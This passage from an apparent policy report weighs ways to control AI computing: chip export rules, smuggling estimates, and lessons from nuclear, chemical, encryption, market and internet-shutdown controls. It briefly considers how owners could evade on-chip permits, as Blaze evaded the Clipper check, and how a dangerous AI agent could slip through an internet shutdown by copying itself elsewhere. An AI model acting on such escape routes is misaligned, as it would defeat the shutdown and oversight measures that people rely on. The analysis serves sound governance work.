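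An operator also needs a licence if it starts providing that much computing to Chinese companies with chips it already has, even if somebody else imported them. Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

The rule makes an exception for computing supplied to a system that only recommends products or content, if the exporter tells BIS. It does not cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips there under the rule, though officials can inspect those sites more easily. A separate part of the rule requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for illegal resale. American companies with data centres in those countries need no licence under this part, but their suppliers must report the shipments monthly.

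A legal challenge could overturn at least part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it doubted its existing powers, and that the bill has not become law. The June order to Anthropic had the same legal weakness. The government has clearer authority to put conditions on a chip's export than to regulate a foreign company's cloud service.

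BIS also argues that a 2023 rule already required a licence if a Chinese company would use more than half of a data centre's computing, and it wants companies that broke that rule to report themselves. Some of these companies had presumably relied on the earlier advice about cloud services. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that Nvidia had told operators earlier in November that at least 51 per cent of their business must come from non-Chinese companies.

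### Stricter bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control bills that congressional leaders have cleared for the annual defence bill. The other two are the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act.

Eastland reports that the AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes measures against remote access. As introduced, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to tell Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, giving Congress time to block them (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

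The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies, then impose controls on foreign suppliers such as ASML. Companies would need US permission to service restricted machines already in China. An earlier version would have banned such servicing.

Support for the bills grew after a scandal involving Nvidia and one of its major customers, the Singapore company Megaspeed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, describe reports that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive, who had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Megaspeed also matters a good deal to the estimates of smuggling.

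### How many chips reach China illegally

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of China's AI computing power and about 60 per cent of the capacity of the Colossus 2 data centre, though the smuggled chips went to many different buyers.

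Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing from legal supply chains, reduced the total to allow for claims that might be false, and then adjusted for undetected smuggling. The last step affects the estimate most. If investigators find a quarter of all smuggled chips, 100,000 confirmed chips imply a total of 400,000. If they find 80 per cent, the total is only 125,000, and if they find 10 per cent, it is a million. Epoch AI's central assumption was about 25 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a very good guide to chip smuggling.

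The other method was based on sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the number of chips each sold in a year, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

Both ranges are very wide, which makes their apparent agreement less useful. The dealer method also borrows heavily from an earlier study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025). CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

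| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk, an analysis newsletter | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

ChinaTalk also started from the CNAS figure, so the three figures are not independent. But even the lowest in the table, 20,000 chips in a year, is far more than a few people could carry in suitcases.

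Much of the detailed evidence comes from two cases. In the larger one, American prosecutors charged several employees of the server maker Supermicro with sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a company that passed them on to China. The indictment states that $510 million worth arrived in April and May 2025, and other passages suggest that at least half of the total reached China. In the other case, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could later account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 missing.

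The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases together make up almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of reported diversions. The charges against the Supermicro employees were still unproven when Epoch AI published in April 2026, and some of Megaspeed's missing chips could be in storage or in another country. Epoch AI allows for this uncertainty by counting between half and all of the Supermicro servers. The evidence is firmer in some smaller cases. Hao Global, for example, accepted responsibility in a plea deal for a scheme in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

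Trade records support the idea that many chips travel through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, especially if goods only pass through a port, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold difference. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found a consistent pattern of diversion in six months of government records and trade data, and thinks its count is almost certainly too low.

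Smuggling also seems to depend on what buyers can get legally. The Financial Times found that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips between April and July 2025, when the H20 needed a licence. Black-market demand appeared to fall when the government lifted that restriction. However, the most sought-after smuggled chip was the much faster B200, so legal sales of weaker chips would probably not end the trade.

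### The bureau that enforces the rules

BIS has to enforce these rules alongside controls on thousands of other products, from machine tools to drone parts. In the 2024 fiscal year it had a budget of about $191 million and fewer than 600 staff, with a single export control officer covering Southeast Asia and Oceania. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case.

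BIS can find a suspicious buyer and still take a long time to bring a case. Epoch AI notes that the public charges came long after BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the company in the indictment. The new rule will add to BIS's workload by requiring it to review licence applications from foreign data centres, read monthly shipment reports and decide whether complicated ownership records are genuine.

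Selling these chips is legal inside China, so China gives American investigators little help. The United States therefore relies on the countries the chips pass through. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington had asked his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), BIS went further with the November 2026 rule, warning that it could respond with import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, and Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use.

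A larger budget would help, but enforcement also depends on trade policy. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) finds that from 2025 to mid-2026 the government focused more on enforcement and also made more use of export controls for foreign policy. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume some Nvidia sales to get China to restart shipments of essential materials. A company may be less willing to spend heavily on compliance if it expects the next trade agreement to remove the rule.

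### What the controls have done to Chinese AI

China has much less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's import records and production figures suggest that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China. China's share includes the chips it makes itself.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, uses Chinese chips instead of Nvidia's. It is one of China's largest, but its capacity equals about 81,000 H100s, or 7 per cent of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. It cost an estimated $6.4 billion and has 170 megawatts of IT power. Per unit of computing, its cost and power are both roughly 2.4 times those of Colossus 2.

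The comparison is useful but narrow. Horinger does not represent the whole country, because other Chinese data centres use Nvidia chips that were bought legally, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled. The comparison also provides little evidence about the controls on Nvidia's exports, because Huawei's problem is making chips. That problem comes largely from separate controls on manufacturing equipment, limited access to foreign factories and memory, and the difficulty of the work itself. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

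Lower revenue may also explain part of the gap. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in a free market. But the chip shortage may also reduce their revenue by limiting how many customers they can serve. China's own decision to restrict H20 imports contributed too, so American controls do not account for the whole gap.

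More direct evidence suggests that limited access to chips holds back particular developers. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that DeepSeek delayed training a model because it was using Huawei chips, and that the company still served most of its output on Western hardware. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, reportedly expects its releases to slow too. Both companies kept releasing strong models, so the controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers and raised their costs without stopping them.

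### Whether controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Opponents argue that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, and that this will eventually make the controls useless. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions for export purposes. Foreign manufacturers responded by developing satellites without American parts, which they could sell without American permission. He fears the same outcome for chips, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

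Export controls give Chinese cloud companies that cannot rely on Nvidia a strong reason to buy from Huawei and help fix its software. Once a company's engineers have adapted their programs to Huawei's chips, it may not return to Nvidia even if the controls end. Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train others, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* investigates that claim and leaves open whether it is technically plausible.

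Supporters reply that China would be doing much of this anyway. Hugging Face notes that China's chip programme began years before the current AI boom, and China's restrictions on the H20 suggest that it wants domestic chips even when American ones are available. The number of chips Huawei ships also makes it look stronger than it is, because each chip has much less computing power than Nvidia's best. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

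The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might remain around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030, but the main problem would then be the chips' weaker performance, which would leave them three to four years behind Nvidia's.

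The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes the stronger claim that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, since a hundredfold increase from even 1 per cent of Nvidia's output would match it. The article's other comparison is more helpful. If the United States exported three million H200s to China in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

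The satellite example is also an imperfect parallel, because European companies already knew how to build satellites in 1998 and could buy most of what they needed outside the United States. Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and have no alternative to them. Substitution is therefore likely to be slow while the controls on equipment and memory hold, whatever happens to sales of finished chips. Those controls depend on the cooperation of the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies would lose business by refusing Chinese orders. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

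## What nuclear, chemical, encryption and market controls achieved

The chip controls date only from October 2022, so they cannot show how well such a system works over decades. Governments have much longer experience of licensing reactors, counting uranium and inspecting chemical plants. They have also restricted encryption, paused stock markets and switched off the internet.

### Licensing nuclear reactors

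In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must license every civilian power reactor, whatever its size, before anyone can run it. The NRC permanently stations inspectors at each operating plant. It can order a reactor to shut down, as it did at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant stayed closed for about two years.

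The NRC has been less firm when the evidence was uncertain. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio by the end of the year, so that workers could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense. An authority that licensed AI data centres would face similar pressure.

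A reactor can also remain dangerous after it stops. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept producing heat and the tsunami disabled the cooling. AI chips pose no such danger once they are off, and the remaining risk comes from copies of the model elsewhere.

Licensing as slow as that for nuclear reactors would work poorly for AI. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took almost four years to approve two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That wait is tolerable for a reactor that may run for 60 years, but a frontier model can be out of date within a year.

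### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers must declare their material and admit inspectors. The inspectors compare a plant's records with their own measurements and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits.

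The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for uranium-235, 25 kilograms in highly enriched uranium or 75 in less enriched material. According to Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, people often mistake these figures for the minimum needed for a bomb. The figures allow for losses in manufacturing, and the US Department of Energy uses only 4 kilograms for plutonium.

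Inspectors also have a timeliness goal, which is to discover a diversion before the country could turn the material into a weapon. According to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, this goal is based on the cautious assumptions that the country already has the necessary secret facilities, has tested its methods and has built the other parts of the bomb. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for less enriched uranium.

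The quantity and the deadline together determine how often inspectors must visit. Moore notes that if the IAEA cut the quantity for plutonium to 4 kilograms, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often. The agency is chronically short of money, so member states treat even this technical number as a political question.

A similar system for AI could base its deadline on how long a forbidden training run would take. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips needed 29 days for 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and 10,000 chips needed 290 days. Monthly visits might therefore catch the 100,000-chip run only as it finished, but would leave plenty of time to find the 10,000-chip run.

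A limit on computing is difficult to set because the dangerous amount keeps changing. The IAEA has used the same figures for uranium since 1980, whereas better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability every year. A regulator would have to revise its limit often and argue about the cost of inspections each time. Chips are also reusable, so a stolen cluster can train one model after another, while eight kilograms of stolen plutonium might make one bomb.

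### Iraq's secret programme and the Additional Protocol

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found the declared material in place. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors had been visiting before the war, when they were mostly limited to the material and buildings that Iraq chose to declare.

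The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. A country that accepts it must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to test for traces of uranium or plutonium. In later reforms, the IAEA began to assess each country's nuclear activities as a whole (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024).

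The Additional Protocol to IAEA safeguards agreements is voluntary. At the end of June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, but only 144 of them also had an Additional Protocol. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021. By November 2025, five months after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but had not regained full access, according to the IAEA (2025).

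Exemptions for small users have also caused problems. States with very little nuclear material could sign a protocol that suspended most inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was a weakness, because a country that was barely inspected might be hiding more than it reported. At the end of 2024, 15 states still had that version. If a computing threshold exempted small data centres, regulators would need a way to check that they really were small.

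The IAEA's board has formally found six countries in breach of their safeguards agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. That is about 3 per cent of the states with agreements, excluding any whose breaches went undetected. Inspectors' samples helped expose North Korea's breach in 1992. In most of the other cases, the first clear evidence came from war, foreign intelligence, exiles or a new government.

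Inspectors looking for secret computing would have one advantage over nuclear inspectors, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced AI chips and could report every sale, whereas uranium ore exists in many countries. Iraq's example suggests that sales records would be more useful than careful counts at the data centres a country had declared.

### Chemical declarations and inspections

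The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 had to ban weapons without stopping ordinary industry from using many of the same chemicals. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and commercial use, as the UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016) explains. Companies report their activities to a national authority, which passes the information to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW then inspects some of the declared sites.

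| Type of site | Amount that allows an inspection | Minimum notice | Normal maximum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, weapons agents with almost no other use | Any declared production | 24 hours | No limit |
| Schedule 2, limited commercial use | 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3, large commercial use | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
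| Plants making other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes a year | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Challenge inspection of any site | None | 12 hours | 84 hours |

The amount of a chemical that triggers inspections is generally ten times the amount a company must declare, according to India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (NACWC). This would be a sensible model for data centres. A government could register sites at 1 megawatt and begin routine inspections at 10 megawatts, so it would already know about sites approaching the higher limit.

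Challenge inspections are meant to deal with hidden sites. Any member can demand one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The treaty text published by the OPCW gives its 41-member Executive Council 12 hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but stopping one takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The accused state cannot vote, but it can protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

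By July 2025, no OPCW member had ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and none seems to have done so since. Members have preferred less confrontational methods. In March 2026, for example, France joined a request under a procedure that gives the other government ten days to explain itself, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). A state that demanded a challenge inspection might have to reveal its intelligence, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing.

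There are also practical obstacles. At the end of May 2025, 51 countries had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points its inspectors should use, and 107 had provided no information about radio frequencies. OPCW staff cannot make up for members' reluctance. In March 2026 the director-general told the Executive Council that staff had no authority to act on their own initiative over allegations in Sudan (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026).

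### What Syria hid

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under Western pressure and declared chemical weapons work at 26 locations. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Syria also handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, all of which had left the country by mid-2014. Yet government forces used sarin again in 2017. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a state this way (AP, 2026).

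OPCW staff had suspected for years that Syria's declaration was false. They had identified 26 problems with it, 19 of which were still unresolved in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). More than 100 further sites may have been involved. Any member could have demanded a challenge inspection of one of them, though the civil war would have made it dangerous and President Bashar al-Assad's government might have obstructed it.

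The proof came only after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government opened the sites. Flatoff reports in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) that the weapons found in May 2026 included rockets of the type used in the 2013 sarin attack on Ghouta, which killed an estimated 1,400 people. Syria corrected its declaration in June. Members restored its voting rights in July, although Abdulghany points out in *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights* that it had not met the conditions they set in 2021. In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first in Syria since 2014, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

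Inspectors could still lose evidence in a country that was cooperating. In August 2025, former weapons experts told them of 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security concerns delayed the visit until January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone, reportedly to a scrapyard.

The treaty therefore led to the removal of a large declared stockpile, but its inspectors failed to find a hidden one. Some of their work in Syria may also soon stop because the United States and other members have been late in paying their dues (Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* describes the shortage).

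Inspectors of AI data centres would find it even harder to establish what had happened before they arrived. Samples from barrels buried in Syria still contained traces of a chemical weapon years later, but a computation leaves no residue on a chip. An operator with 12 hours' notice could not remove 100,000 chips, but could easily delete the model and the records of its training. Inspectors would need logs or power readings stored where the operator could not change them.

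### The Clipper chip and the export of encryption

In April 1993 the Clinton administration introduced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency had designed to encrypt telephone calls. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's secret key. Investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen to the calls.

For this to work, each chip had to send a short block of data containing an encrypted copy of the key for that call. The receiving chip ran a 16-bit check on the block and would not work if the check failed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could get past the check by trying random blocks until one passed. With only 65,536 possible values, this took about 42 minutes on average. The call was still encrypted, but the block contained no key that the government could use.

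Blaze's method let Clipper Chip users escape the government's control while keeping the chip's protection. It did not expose anybody else's calls. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* is therefore wrong to describe the flaw as one that let unauthorised parties exploit the backdoor. On-chip permits could be evaded in a similar way, because the owner of an AI chip would have both the same motive and physical possession of the chip.

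Few customers other than the government bought Clipper telephones, and the scheme had ended by 1996. The CyberScoop article acknowledges that comparing Clipper with a kill switch has limits, since Clipper threatened the secrecy of calls while a kill switch threatens the availability of a service. But it argues that both build a weakness into systems people depend on. For frontier models, much of that weakness already exists. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI could both withdraw their models without any law requiring it.

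The United States also restricted exports of encryption, which it legally classed as a munition. In the 1990s companies could generally export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allowed about 1.1 trillion possible keys. In 1997 a graduate student in California used a network of about 250 computers to find the right one in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have been far beyond reach.

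The limit could not keep stronger encryption inside the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995. Volunteers in Europe legally rebuilt a later version by scanning thousands of printed pages.

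Foreigners did not need American code for encryption. The main ideas had been in academic journals since the 1970s, and a 1999 survey led by researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that the export controls were losing them sales without making anyone safer. In January 2000 the government allowed exports of retail encryption with keys of any length to most of the world, after a single technical review of each product.

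Encryption software escaped control because copies cost almost nothing, ran on ordinary computers and could not be recalled. Open-weight models also cost almost nothing to copy and cannot be recalled, but the best ones need expensive hardware. Chips differ from encryption software in all three respects, and each additional chip has to be made in a factory. The history of encryption is therefore good evidence against controlling published models or research, but much weaker evidence against controlling chips.

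The effects of a bad rule can also last for years. Many websites kept supporting the weakened encryption of the 1990s for old customers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick modern browsers and servers into using it. If governments require a special control in AI chips, they should plan how to remove it.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges have long experience of stopping fast automated systems. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within minutes. At the worst point, an automatic control in Chicago paused trading in the most important share-index future for five seconds, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The market-wide halt introduced after the 1987 crash did not operate because the fall was slightly too small.

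Under current rules, all American share trading stops automatically for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 per cent. If it falls 20 per cent, trading stops for the rest of the day. Separate limits restrict sudden moves in individual shares.

Researchers disagree about whether trading halts calm investors. A 1994 study by Lee, Ready and Seguin of halts in individual New York shares found that prices were 50 to 115 per cent more volatile on the first full day after a halt than after comparable periods without one. But most of those halts followed important news, and the effect of the news is hard to separate from that of the halt.

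Investors may also rush to sell before a halt stops them, which economists call the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues show mathematically how this can make prices more volatile near the limit and a halt more likely. This may have happened in China in January 2016, when a new system halted trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5 per cent and closed the market if they fell 7 per cent. On two of the first four trading days, prices fell 5 per cent, and within minutes of reopening the fall reached 7 per cent. Officials suspended the system after the second closure.

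The American halts in March 2020 went better. The 7 per cent limit stopped trading four times. The market closed lower than that on three of those days, but its losses never reached the next limit of 13 per cent. A group of exchanges and financial firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had calmed the market, and found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were judging their own system, but the wide gap between the two limits probably helped.

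AI developers could react to a threshold in the same way. A company that expected a moratorium might hurry to start a large training run, or to buy chips as Chinese companies did before export controls tightened. Companies need time to prepare for a limit, but publishing it long before it takes effect also makes this kind of rush more likely.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

After the flash crash, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required brokers to check orders automatically before they reached an exchange. A broker's systems had to reject orders that were clearly mistaken or that exceeded set financial limits, and its chief executive had to certify the controls every year. The rule was fully in force by the end of 2011.

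On 1 August 2012 the broker Knight Capital installed new software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened, old code on the eighth kept sending orders that had already been filled. Within 45 minutes Knight had made more than 4 million trades and lost about $440 million.

The SEC found that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. The company had no automatic limit on its total exposure that could have stopped the orders, and no clear plan for such an emergency. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which increased the losses. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, far less than the company had already lost from the error.

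Knight's failure resembles OpenAI's two-and-a-half-hour delay in September 2026, when an automatic stop failed and staff were unsure what to do. Both companies controlled their machines and had every reason to stop them. The SEC's rule had not ensured that Knight's controls worked, and a yearly certificate is a poor substitute for a drill in which staff trigger the shutdown themselves.

Exchanges later offered brokers kill switches that cancel a firm's orders and block new ones. These work well because every order has to pass through the exchange. The exchange can also cancel some mistaken trades afterwards, as American exchanges did after the flash crash, but nobody can undo the theft of a password or recall a copied model.

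### Internet shutdowns

Governments that want to cut off communications usually order telecoms companies to do it. On the night of 27 January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's main internet providers disappeared from the global network one after another within about 15 minutes. The sequence suggested that somebody was phoning each company in turn. The companies depended on government licences, and Vodafone said Egyptian law obliged it to comply.

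The speed depends on how many companies are involved. In November 2019 Iran took about a day to cut its international connections to around 5 per cent of normal, because it had more providers and wanted to keep its domestic network running. An order to cut off a data centre with several carriers would probably take effect at a speed between these two cases, but it would leave the computers inside switched on.

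Some traffic always gets through an internet shutdown. In Egypt, one provider that served the stock exchange stayed online for several days, and other people used satellite links or dial-up numbers in Europe. A government that only wants to disrupt a protest can accept these gaps, but a dangerous AI agent might need just one remaining connection to copy itself elsewhere.

Internet shutdowns have become routine in some countries. The campaign group Access Now and its partners counted 296 in 54 countries in 2024. Governments have ordered them during wars, elections and protests, and to stop pupils from cheating in exams. In Indian-administered Kashmir, high-speed mobile internet was unavailable for about 18 months from August 2019. India's Supreme Court ruled in January 2020 that such orders could not be indefinite and that officials must publish them, but the restriction continued for another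 year.

It is also unclear whether internet shutdowns achieve their purpose. Jan Rydzak's 2019 study of India found that violent protests tended to increase after shutdowns, perhaps because organisers could no longer coordinate peaceful ones. Governments often cut the internet where they already expect violence, which may explain part of the link. In Egypt, the protests spread to more places after the shutdown.

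The record supports one of the main objections to the AI Kill Switch Act, that a power meant for emergencies can become an ordinary political tool. The Kashmir case also strengthens the argument for orders that expire automatically, because a right to go to court is not enough if the restriction stays in force while the court deliberates.

### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Writers on AI control cite nuclear weapons more often than any of these other examples. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for something like an International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. According to Horowitz and Kahn's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also held up the agency as a model.

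Supporters mostly rely on the similarity between chips and uranium. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) calls nuclear technology and AI "more different than alike", but observes that nuclear bombs and large language models both require physical inputs that few countries can produce. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that verification for AI could become about as manageable as it has been for nuclear arms, if it concentrates on chips and governments develop the methods in time.

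Critics reply that AI is a general-purpose technology with thousands of harmless uses, unlike a nuclear weapon, which has a single purpose. They add that private companies lead AI development, that software is hard to monitor, and that governments lack the agreement about AI's danger that they had about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison raises false hopes and distracts from practical rules for each industry. Sastry and colleagues, who favour regulating computing power, accept that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that releasing a model's weights has no nuclear equivalent.

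Hatz takes a middle position, arguing that a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it gives people precise terms, shows what has failed and makes ambitious ideas easier to discuss. The Baruch Plan of 1946, for example, would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and China could easily see an American-controlled limit on chips the same way.

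The critics' arguments, like Ball's objection to licensing, are stronger against regulating every use of AI than against controlling the few sites that can train a frontier model. Nuclear secrets leaked too. Soviet spies obtained American bomb designs within a few years, but controls on nuclear material kept slowing other countries long after the basic knowledge had spread.

The nuclear record does not justify confidence that inspectors alone will find a determined cheat. Treaties that try to adapt nuclear safeguards to computing would have to rely heavily on chip sales records and national intelligence.

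| Control | Trigger and who enforced it | How failures came to light | Where the comparison with computing holds | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor licensing | Any civilian power reactor; national regulator | Accidents and plant inspections | Large fixed sites that are costly to close | AI changes too fast for reviews that take years |
| Nuclear safeguards | Declared material, with goals based on 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of highly enriched uranium-235; IAEA | Mostly war, intelligence and exiles, sometimes samples | A scarce physical input with few suppliers | The dangerous amount of computing keeps falling, and weights can be copied |
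| Chemical weapons treaty | Routine inspections from 10 kilograms to 200 tonnes a year; OPCW | Attacks and changes of government | Mostly peaceful industry with trade secrets to protect | Computing leaves no residue to sample |
| Encryption controls | Exported keys above 40 bits; US government | Independent researchers and software already abroad | Published models also spread freely, and owners will attack built-in controls | Nobody can copy a chip over the internet |
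| Market controls | A 7 per cent fall, or orders above a broker's limits; exchanges and brokers | Trading records, often within minutes | Automated systems can do great damage before people react | Orders pass through an exchange, which can cancel some trades later |
| Internet shutdowns | An official order; telecoms companies | Outside measurements, within minutes | A few licensed companies can act quickly | A disconnected AI system can keep running |

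## Calculations of how much computing a rule can reach

A limit on computing works best if a few owners hold most of the chips and a dangerous model always needs many of them. Researchers have tried to measure both conditions. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, but the computing needed for a given ability is falling fast, and running a finished model takes very little.

### Who holds the world's AI chips

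By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equal to about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some had not yet been installed, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024.

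A rule for five companies would reach most of the world's AI computing, but the chips are much less concentrated by site. The ten largest data centres had about 2.6 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, based on adding up Epoch AI's records for individual sites. That is about a sixth of what was running worldwide, if the total was 16 million. The true share could be higher because the records are incomplete, but a rule for the ten largest sites would still miss most of the world's AI computing.

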